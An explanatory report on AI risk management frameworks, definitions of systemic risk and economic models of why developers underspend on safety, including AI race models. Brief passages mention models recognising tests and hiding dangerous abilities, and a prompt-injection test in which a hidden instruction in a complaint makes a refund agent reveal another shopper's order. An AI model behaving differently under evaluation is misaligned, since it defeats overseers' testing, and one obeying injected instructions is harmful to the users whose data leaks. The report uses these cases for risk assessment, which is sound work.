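# Risk management frameworks for AI developers and the conflict between safety and profit

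## What is AI risk management, and what makes a risk systemic?

AI risk management means repeatedly setting risk criteria, finding and analysing an AI system's risks, judging them against the criteria, and reducing them. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have long managed risk this way. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began doing so recently, and much of what they do is voluntary. They also face commercial pressure to release models, because they receive the revenue while most of the risk falls on other people.

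The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes a decision of this kind that several companies faced in 2025. Their pre-release tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, though nobody had shown that the models would do so. The companies released them with additional safeguards, meaning measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Releasing such a model brings a developer customers and sales, some of which it would lose by waiting. The public gets a better model, but also a small, unmeasured chance of a catastrophe whose victims would mostly be people who had never been the company's customers. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls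 on people other than the one who makes it.

### The five stages

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a paper led from the University of Oxford, divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The order follows ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard.

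Planning comes before testing. The developer decides what the system is for, who might use or misuse it, and what the risk management process should achieve. It also sets a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk that an organisation or a regulator will accept. Mature industries express this tolerance as a number. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability in a model at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One example is "Can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon". Such a threshold is a proxy for risk rather than a measure of it, because it leaves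 out how many people would try to build a weapon and what else would stop them.

Some developers also assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If each company compares its new model with its competitors' latest ones, every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues find that the companies share no common baseline.

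In the identification stage, the developer looks for sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the consequences. For the 2025 models, the source might be knowledge of pathogens, and the event a novice obtaining a working protocol. Engineers have structured methods for this stage. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through each part of a process and asks what would happen if something the design calls for were missing, or if there were more or less of it than intended. A fishbone analysis works backwards from an event to its possible causes. Both methods were developed for bounded systems, and a general-purpose model is far from bounded. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many developers concentrate on what a model can do and attend less systematically to the tools, access and settings in which people will use it. Records of past incidents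 only partly fill this gap, because many of the databases rely on voluntary reports and so tend to collect the events that drew attention.

Analysis then estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk. Developers rely mainly on model evaluations, which test a model's abilities and tendencies. To estimate risk from the test scores, they also need a risk model that describes how those abilities could lead to harm. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a simple one for ransomware. A moderately resourced criminal group attacks small and medium-sized businesses, using AI to collect email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and losses grow. Developers have to estimate each part of this sequence, but they have little historical data on rare and extreme events. Test scores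 can also understate a model's abilities if testers give it fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities may go undetected.

In the evaluation stage, the developer compares the result with the criteria from the planning stage. If the risk is too high, the developer reduces it and assesses it again. If the risk is acceptable, the developer can move on to deployment, which means making an AI system available to the public, to selected customers or inside the company. Outsiders know least about internal deployment, although the most advanced systems are often used there first.

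At this point, some developers' frameworks also weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. The standards describe cost-benefit analysis, which compares the expected gains and losses of each option. Ziosi and colleagues think it is a poor fit because frontier AI involves a lot of deep uncertainty, effects on the public, and harms that nobody can price, and the method handles all of these badly.

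Risk reduction has its own order of priority, set out in Guide 51, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for writers of safety standards. *Safety aspects* (2014), as the guide is titled, ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because design features tend to keep working, while guards can fail or be bypassed and users may ignore instructions. In AI, the nearest thing to safe design is keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to a model that has the knowledge is a guard. If the risk is still unacceptable after all these measures, the developer should add further safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model.

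### Two definitions of risk

A developer can complete all five stages correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on how it defines risk. ISO 31000 and Guide 51 define it differently.

ISO 31000, a standard written for any organisation and any activity, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reprints the 2018 text with ISO's notes, under which an effect can be positive or negative and can create opportunities as well as threats. An older ISO vocabulary, excerpted in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, has the same definition and lists financial, health and safety, and environmental goals among the possible objectives. Under this definition, a delayed launch that might miss its sales target is a risk, and so is a launch that might lead to an epidemic, provided that an epidemic would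 interfere with one of the organisation's objectives.

Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, so a missed sales target does not count. European lawmakers chose this product-safety meaning for the EU AI Act. Article 3(2), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk in almost the same words as the guide.

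In a hypothetical example, a developer can lower the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1% by testing further, at a cost of $50 million in tests and sales lost to the delay. The accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $500 million.

- Expected harm prevented: 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million.
- Expected loss prevented for the company: 1% of $500 million, or $5 million.

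Return on investment is what a company gains from spending, relative to what it spends. Here the company gets back only $5 million on $50 million, even though the spending prevents twice its cost in harm. A manager who applies ISO 31000 with purely commercial objectives will follow the standard and still record the delay as the larger risk. Under Guide 51, the risk is the 2% chance of $10 billion in harm, not the $50 million, and the manager has to ask whether that risk is tolerable.

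The two documents overlap more than the example suggests. If a company includes public safety in its objectives, the whole $100 million counts under ISO 31000. Guide 51 also lists cost effectiveness among the factors that can determine tolerable risk, and it calls for a review of the tolerable level when improvements become economically feasible. The main difference is whose values set the limit. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Risk-bearing capacity, a technique in a companion standard to ISO 31000, instead measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A rich company could stay well within its capacity while exposing strangers to a risk that they would refuse.

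The guide's approach also has a weakness, because someone has to find out how much risk society accepts. For frontier AI, researchers have proposed using public input and panels of affected groups, but there is no agreed limit.

The choice of definition also changes what counts as treating a risk. Under ISO 31000, "risk treatment" includes transferring a risk or accepting it. A developer that buys insurance has treated its own risk, but the public is as exposed as before unless the insurer demands safer conduct. Ziosi and colleagues therefore exclude transfer and acceptance from their fifth stage and count only measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm. They take the sequence of stages from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority for the content, which is sensible when the people at risk are outside the company.

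### Three meanings of systemic risk

Some externalities harm one bystander, while others spread through a market or a whole society. The risk of such widespread harm is usually called "systemic risk", although financial regulators, AI researchers and European lawmakers use the term to mean different things.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* traces this definition to a report by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board for the G20. Reference works such as *Systemic Risk*, from the International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI), still use it. The classic mechanism is contagion. Depositors who fear for one bank withdraw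 their money, the bank cannot turn its long-term loans into cash fast enough, and depositors at other banks start to fear for theirs.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, applied this meaning to AI for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability. They are concerned about both contagion and common exposure. If many banks rely on the same AI model, one flaw or corrupt update could make them all fail at once, without any loss passing from bank to bank. Stress tests based on what banks owe each other would capture this risk poorly. Cecchetti and colleagues also point out that AI developers' risk preferences may not match what is best for society, and that the developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors.

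AI researchers often use "systemic" to mean something more diffuse. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they include risks to the labour market and human autonomy in the third group. Suppose thousands of employers adopt capable AI systems and a whole occupation shrinks, even though every system worked as intended and nobody misused one. A bank supervisor might not call this systemic, because no firm has failed. The harm comes from many ordinary deployments combined, so it is hard to attribute to any one release.

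The third meaning is the legal one, in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act. It has several parts, and a risk must meet them together:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(64) sets at or above the level recorded in the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
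- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on a model and pass it on to users.

The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. An example is a leading model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and that reaches the public through many other companies' products. Under the first condition, a narrow credit-scoring system may discriminate against millions of people without creating a systemic risk, because it is not a general-purpose model. The same goes for a hundred banks that all depend on one outdated model, although this would greatly worry a financial supervisor. EU law also uses the financial meaning of the term. BCL's *Main concepts*, a page by Luxembourg's central bank, quotes the rules that set up the European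 Systemic Risk Board, which still define systemic risk in terms of disruption in the financial system.

Whether a risk from the models of 2025 counts as systemic depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues classify help with biological weapons as malicious use, so in their scheme it is not a systemic risk, but under the AI Act it can be. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) takes four examples of systemic risk from the Act's introductory recitals: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also uses the legal definition. Developers' own safety frameworks tend to start from particular dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or automating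 AI research. The slow decline of an occupation fits badly into these frameworks, since no test of a single model would reveal it.

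## Why might a profit-seeking developer spend too little on safety?

A developer that delays a release for more testing bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this choice in several ways and attribute the underspending on safety to different causes. A remedy for one cause may have no effect on another.

### A release decision in numbers

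In a hypothetical example, a developer has finished a model and can release it now or test it for another three months. Releasing now would earn $200 million more. The extra testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. Such an accident would cost society $20 billion, of which the developer would pay $2 billion.

| | Developer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | $200 million | $200 million |
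| Cost of an accident | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by waiting (1.5% of the cost) | $30 million | $300 million |
| Net effect of waiting | −$170 million | +$100 million |

The developer releases at once, although waiting would be better for society. Managers who accept every figure in the table and are not reckless can still make this choice, because the company will never have to pay the other $18 billion.

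A developer's liability share is the fraction of the total harm that it pays for, here 10%. Waiting prevents $300 million in expected harm and saves the developer its share of that amount. The developer waits if this saving is at least the $200 million that waiting costs, which requires a share of at least 200/300, or two thirds. It would then be liable for about $13.3 billion of the $20 billion. In general, the required share is the profit lost by waiting divided by the expected harm that waiting prevents. Damages and compulsory insurance can raise the share, but an uninsured company with $5 billion in assets could pay for at most a quarter of this accident, however strict the law.

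The example makes a large simplification by counting the $200 million as society's gain as well as the developer's. Some of that money may come from sales that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. If $120 million of it does, society loses only $80 million by waiting, and the case for testing is stronger than in the table. The example may also understate the loss from waiting, because customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it. If three months of earlier use were worth another $150 million to them, waiting would cost society $350 million and prevent only $300 million of harm. Immediate release would then be better for society, but a developer that bore more than two thirds of the harm would still wait. Whether waiting is better for society therefore depends on benefits and losses that do not appear in the company's accounts.

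### How much a company spends to protect itself

Unlike the choice between releasing and waiting, most safety spending can be adjusted gradually, for example by hiring one more tester or filtering a little more data. Gordon and Loeb (2002) studied this kind of spending in computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, they asked how much a company should pay to protect a set of data. They assumed that every extra dollar makes a break-in less likely, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing.

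In one of their cases, a company expects to lose $400,000 unless it improves its security, and spending z dollars cuts the chance of the loss from 100% to 1/(1 + z/100,000). The best budget is $100,000, which is a quarter of the expected loss, well below the limit, and leaves a 50% chance of the loss. Spending another $100,000 would lower the chance to a third, but this would reduce the expected loss by only about $67,000. So a company that bears all the harm can still sensibly leave a lot of risk in place. Remaining risk therefore doesn't prove that a developer has spent too little. It is better to compare its spending with what it would spend if it counted everyone's losses.

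Now suppose the same company bears only a tenth of the harm, like the developer in the release example. Its own expected loss is $40,000, and the first dollar of security would reduce that loss by only 40 cents, so it has no financial reason to spend anything. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, describes an extension that calculates the best budget for society by adding the costs to other organisations and individuals to the company's own loss.

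Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may do best to neglect its weakest points. In their second family of curves, very vulnerable data is so expensive to protect that the money is better spent elsewhere. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one particular curve, the company should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. By analogy, a developer might focus on weaknesses it can fix cheaply and leave an expensive one alone, even if that one is the most dangerous to outsiders.

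The 37% figure should not become a budget rule for AI. Other researchers have found curves for which it fails, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges, and a frontier developer would first have to know how quickly its own spending lowers the risk. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, because their model assumes a risk-neutral company and they considered this unrealistic when the loss is immense. A risk-neutral company treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size.

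### Safety in an AI supply chain

A developer often sells its model to other companies, which build it into their own products. Safety then depends on what both sides spend and on how they divide the money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a theoretical paper, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. In one of its examples, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

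The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, adds its own safety training and decides how much to produce. In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to care about safety, because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

Each firm wants a certain total amount of safety training behind its product, measured in units of data:

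k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- b is the accident penalty, the part of a firm's accident costs that more safety training can remove. Larger fines raise it.
- A is how strongly the firm's profit reacts to its costs. It depends on the size of the market, the number of rivals and how similar their products are.
- λ is the price of one more unit of safety data.
- β is how quickly accidents become rarer as the data accumulates.

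The formula comes from comparing the firm's cost of accidents, Ab/k^β in lost profit, with its cost of data, λk. One more unit of data saves βAb/k^(1+β), so the firm keeps buying until this saving falls to λ. Solving for k gives the formula. The total k includes whatever the provider has contributed, adjusted for how well general training carries over to the firm's own task. The firm pays for the rest, or for nothing if the provider has contributed enough.

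With β = 1, the formula becomes the square root of bA/λ. Doubling the penalty b then raises investment by about 41% (a factor of √2) and makes avoidable accidents 29% rarer. To halve those accidents, a regulator would have to quadruple the penalty. The same square root applies to a firm that pays for only part of the harm. If it pays for a tenth, it aims for about 32% of the safety training it would want if it paid for all the harm.

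The provider may invest too little because it pays for all of its own safety work but receives only part of the value, with its share depending on its bargaining power. Suppose it charges a subscription and captures half the gains from each deal, and each firm's benefit from its data grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the firms add safety training of their own, the provider buys only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the whole industry's profits. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone, and a safer model would help its rivals just as much.

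This comparison is with the industry's own profits, which exclude harm to anyone else. A provider can therefore spend less on safety than would be best for its customers, even without counting harm to bystanders.

Competition has the opposite effect on the firms that use the model. A firm that cuts its accident costs can take sales from its rivals, which gives it a reason to invest even though those sales only move from one company to another. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than a cartel maximising the industry's profits would choose. More rivals do not necessarily mean more safety. Each of the five firms earns less than it would with a single rival and so has less to protect, which makes its target about 17% lower than in a market of two.

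Tsoy also tests what happens when the law moves liability from the firms to the provider. If the law only divides existing liability differently, investment stays the same and the provider charges higher fees. If it adds new liability, investment can rise when safety work prevents most accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment can fall. This qualifies the release example, where the developer's own share decided the outcome. If companies can freely pass costs along through their contracts, the total liability in the chain matters more than any one company's share.

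These results do not cover the hardest cases. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. These include bad advice from a travel chatbot, but not a 2% chance of a $20 billion accident. The analysis of regulation also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to make everyone comply, whereas real auditors would have to rely on imperfect tests.

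### When a weak rule lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a simpler model and finds that a weak standard can reduce safety. In it, one company creates a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.

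In one worked example, a creator and a specialist develop a product whose safety starts at zero, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, they split the revenue equally, the creator brings safety to 0.25, and the specialist raises it to 0.50. A regulator then requires the specialist, but not the creator, to reach 0.49. Although the product already exceeds that level, the rule changes the bargaining. The creator can now take about 88% of the revenue, because the specialist must either reach 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist complies and makes no profit, while the creator does slightly less safety work than before and almost doubles its gain. The final product's safety is 0.49, lower than without the rule.

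That drop is small, and the units have no real-world meaning. But Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind will backfire. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way, because a specialist that stays in the market has to meet it.

Regulating both companies gives a much better result. If the creator has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, final safety doubles and both companies earn more than without regulation. They could have agreed to this privately, but the specialist moves last and would gain by stopping short of 1.0. The rule makes the agreement binding, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. However, the companies gain only because customers in this model pay for the extra safety. Where the harm falls on outsiders, customers would pay much less for it, and the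 companies would have less reason to welcome the rule.

Tsoy attributes the backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' model to its simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. Neither side has tested its model on data from real AI companies, so the dispute remains theoretical. Both models give reason not to set a standard below what companies already achieve, because such a standard changes nothing in Tsoy's model and can do harm in Laufer and colleagues' model.

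### When developers race

So far, a developer that pays for more of the harm has had more reason to be careful. In a race, even a developer that would suffer the whole disaster itself may cut its precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their assumptions are few:

- There are n teams. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
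- A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A high μ therefore means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

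Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival with the same level of safety. Against this, the team runs an extra risk of ε in the one race out of n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

If the result is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. The main finding is that teams responding sensibly to each other can end up at a dangerously low level of safety that none of them would have chosen without the race.

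The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also cover teams that know their own skill and teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

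These results describe the model and are not forecasts, since nobody knows the value of μ or e for real companies. The last column shows that, in the model, the safest of the three cases is always the one in which teams don't know where they stand. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, enmity can represent the business a company loses if a rival finishes first. Higher liability would not necessarily correct underspending on safety, since every team in the model already regards a disaster as the worst possible outcome. If only one team becomes more careful, the main effect is to make a less careful rival more likely to win. Anthropic also invokes this collective action problem. Armstrong and colleagues suggest measures that change the race itself, such as building trust, sharing discoveries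 and merging projects.

Several of the conclusions weaken when the assumptions change. The original paper already contains an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. At μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

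The warning about information also does not always hold. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states that compete to introduce a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while a narrow gap gives them reason to compete harder. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. This matters for AI companies because a small lead is less decisive in a market where several of them can sell similar models than in a contest with one winner.

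The followers may hold back as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competition between states, finds that a state that is behind does not use the risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. A race therefore does not necessarily lead everyone to neglect safety. The weakest assumption may be that every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. If so, a team that skimped on safety would also perform worse.

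### Do buyers pay for safety?

A commercial version of this objection is that businesses will pay more for a reliable AI system, so the developer can earn back what it spent on safety. A business doesn't want to put a system in front of its customers that invents refund policies or leaks their data. The provider Tsoy describes charges higher fees for a safer model, even though it pays for none of the accidents.

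Computer security offers some evidence that companies can spend heavily on protection and still spend too little. *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, a study that uses the financial industry as its example, points out that private companies put a great deal of money and staff into security. They would hardly do so if most of the benefit went to others. Yet *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, a survey study from the University of Maryland, describes a strong tendency to underinvest. It also found that companies were more likely to invest when they treated security as an important part of their internal controls for financial reporting, so a company's accounting practices may affect how much it spends on security.

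The frequency of accidents also does not show whether a developer spends too little on safety. Gordon and Loeb cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a security breach within a year, with average losses of more than $2 million among the organisations that gave figures. They took this as a sign that many companies spent too little on security. But in their own model, a company with the best possible security budget would still suffer breaches, so the inference is weak.

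Whether customers will pay for safer AI depends largely on whether they would notice the harm. A bank can see that a chatbot gives its customers wrong answers, and it can change supplier. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to build a weapon. In the release example, the developer would wait at its existing 10% share only if customers paid at least $170 million more for the tested model than for the untested one. They might pay that if the three months of testing also made the model better at their work. If the tests only lowered the risk to strangers, the developer would have to get the $170 million from another source.

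## What does the NIST framework ask of a developer, and where does business value enter?

A developer deciding whether to give up $170 million for the safety of strangers can follow an official framework. In the United States, the general one is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, wrote it under a law that Congress passed in 2020. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector, whether they build AI systems or only use them.

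NIST draws on both definitions of risk described earlier. As in ISO 31000, the effects of an AI system can be good or bad. The risk of a harmful effect depends on how likely it is and how much damage it would do to individuals, communities, society or the planet. Harm to people outside the company therefore counts as risk even if the company loses nothing.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern sets up policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Map establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, Measure tests the system, and Manage covers the decision whether to proceed and the response to remaining risks. The functions break down into 72 numbered subcategories, such as GOVERN 1.3, and an organisation may apply all of them or choose among them.

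### A customer-service agent from plan to release

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to sell online shops an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent reads shoppers' complaints, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The developer expects it to handle ten million conversations in its first year. The shops pay for the agent, but many of its mistakes will hurt the shoppers.

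Much of Govern should be in place before work on the agent starts. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk (GOVERN 2.3), and company policy should foster a "safety-first mindset" (GOVERN 4.1). Business considerations first enter at GOVERN 1.3, under which the company needs procedures for setting "the needed level of risk management activities based on the organization's risk tolerance". A company that accepts more risk can therefore justify doing less testing, and will probably find fewer problems as a result.

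In the Map function, the team describes the agent's purpose, its users, the relevant laws and its possible effects, good and bad (MAP 1.1). The team also clearly defines the "business value or context of business use" (MAP 1.4), which here could be $40 million in first-year sales. The company then determines and documents its risk tolerances (MAP 1.5). It might decide to tolerate at most 50,000 wrongly refused refunds and 100 leaks of a shopper's personal data in a year.

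NIST does not say which of these two steps should come first. Managers may already know what the agent will earn when they decide how much risk to accept. Setting a risk limit before estimating earnings would prevent this.

The team also examines and documents the agent's potential benefits (MAP 3.1) and potential costs (MAP 3.2). The benefits include quicker replies and lower wage bills for the shops. The costs have to include "non-monetary costs" that result from errors, so a shopper's loss of privacy belongs in the record even if the company never has to pay for it. But MAP 3.2 links these costs to the organisation's own risk tolerance and gives no rule for weighing them against the benefits. The team then estimates how likely and how large each effect is (MAP 5.1), using sources such as incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The company should then know enough to make an initial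 decision about whether to go ahead, including whether the task needs AI at all.

Under the Measure function, developers test the most significant risks first (MEASURE 1.1), in conditions similar to real use (MEASURE 2.3). For this agent, some testers should act as hostile shoppers, for example by hiding an instruction in a complaint that tells the agent to reveal somebody else's order. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built tests for this kind of attack, known as prompt injection or agent hijacking. NIST (2026) warns in slides from March that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt their methods. A developer that runs only a standard benchmark could therefore record far fewer leaks than will occur once shoppers use the agent.

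MEASURE 1.3 calls for regular assessments involving experts who did not build the system "and/or independent assessors". The company may therefore use its own staff from another team. NIST notes that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but does not require it.

Suppose the tests give these yearly estimates for three versions of the agent:

| Version | Refunds wrongly refused | Leaks of personal data | First-year sales |
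|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40,000 | 2,000 | $40 million |
| With a filter for suspicious messages | 45,000 | 400 | $40 million |
| With the filter and access to fewer records | 45,000 | 50 | $38 million |

The filter blocks some honest complaints, so wrong refusals rise slightly. Restricting access prevents most of the remaining leaks, but the agent can no longer handle gifts and shared accounts, and some shops lose interest.

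MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to setting a pass mark in the framework. The company should demonstrate that the agent is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. With a tolerance of 100 leaks, only the third version passes. If managers had chosen 500, the second version would also pass, and the company would keep the extra $2 million in sales. It could document either number equally well under MAP 1.5. GOVERN 5.1 asks the company to collect and consider feedback from outside the team, so shoppers might influence the number, but they could not veto it.

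The company makes the release decision in the Manage function. Under MANAGE 1.1, it determines whether the agent achieves its purposes and objectives, and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Those objectives may be commercial. This does little damage in the case of wrongly refused refunds, because shops will drop an agent that infuriates their customers, which gives the company a commercial reason to fix the problem. It has less commercial reason to prevent leaks, since the shops may never hear of most of them.

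MANAGE 1.2 lets the company rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods", so its budget can affect the ranking. Under MANAGE 1.3, the company can respond to a risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Insurance against lawsuits over the leaks would therefore count as a response, as it would under ISO 31000.

Finally, MANAGE 1.4 calls for a record of the remaining risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", in this case the shops and the shoppers. It does not mention people who never use the system. This leaves out few of the people a refund agent could harm, such as a gift recipient whose address leaks, but nearly all the victims of a biological weapon that a frontier model might help someone build. Other parts of the framework cover affected communities. For example, MANAGE 4.3 calls for the company to tell them about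 incidents and errors.

NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the functions to a particular technology or setting. Its Generative AI Profile does this for systems that produce text, images and other content. According to NIST, the profile is based on the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources" of the organisation using it. A developer using the profile therefore still decides for itself how much risk to accept.

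### Can a company choose its own tolerance and still have to stop?

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) explains that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level depends heavily on context and use. Under the framework, companies should follow existing laws and sector rules and, where there are none, "define reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves.

Some sectors do have such criteria. If the developer sold its agent to banks, for example, it would have to consider the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator. OCC (2026), a framework for the regulator's examiners, covers banks' use of AI in customer service and includes illustrative risk tiers, human oversight and the management of outside vendors. Developers have no agreed limit to adopt for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

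NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This definition works well for a company that risks its own money, but when a developer's model endangers strangers, they bear most of the risk, and the developer's "tolerance" is largely a readiness to let them bear it.

In the same text, NIST says a company should safely halt both development and deployment when the level of risk is unacceptable, and not resume until it can manage the risks well enough. Its three examples of unacceptable risk are that serious harm is about to happen, that severe harm is already happening, or that "catastrophic risks are present".

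There are two possible ways to reconcile this with a self-chosen tolerance. "Unacceptable" could mean above the company's own tolerance, but then a company with a high enough tolerance would never have to stop. Or the three examples could apply to every company, so that each chooses its tolerance within an outer limit. The wording favours the second reading, because whether severe harm is occurring does not depend on what a company is willing to accept.

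The outer limit is clear only in some cases. An agent that is leaking thousands of addresses should go offline, but NIST gives no probability at which a catastrophic risk becomes "present". When developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, a strict reader might have told them to stop, while a more lenient one could have replied that the additional safeguards managed the risk sufficiently. The framework leaves that judgement to the developers. Even on the strict reading, it is voluntary and says only that they "should" stop.

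NIST acknowledges these limits. It says that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where the problem of specifying risk tolerance remains unresolved. Frontier AI looks like such a case. NIST also writes that organisations need suitable accountability, culture and incentives, and that the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". If a developer pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes, completing all 72 subcategories does not change that share.

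### Harm across many products

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes AI risks as potentially "systemic or localized", without the legal conditions that European law attaches to "systemic". Suppose 300 shops use the refund agent and a faulty update makes it reject valid claims at all of them on the same morning. One shop could cope by hiring temporary staff, but there would not be enough temporary staff for all 300. Or suppose the agent works perfectly and the shops lay off most of their customer-service workers. Both possibilities belong in the Map stage, because MAP 1.1 covers effects on communities and society as well as on users.

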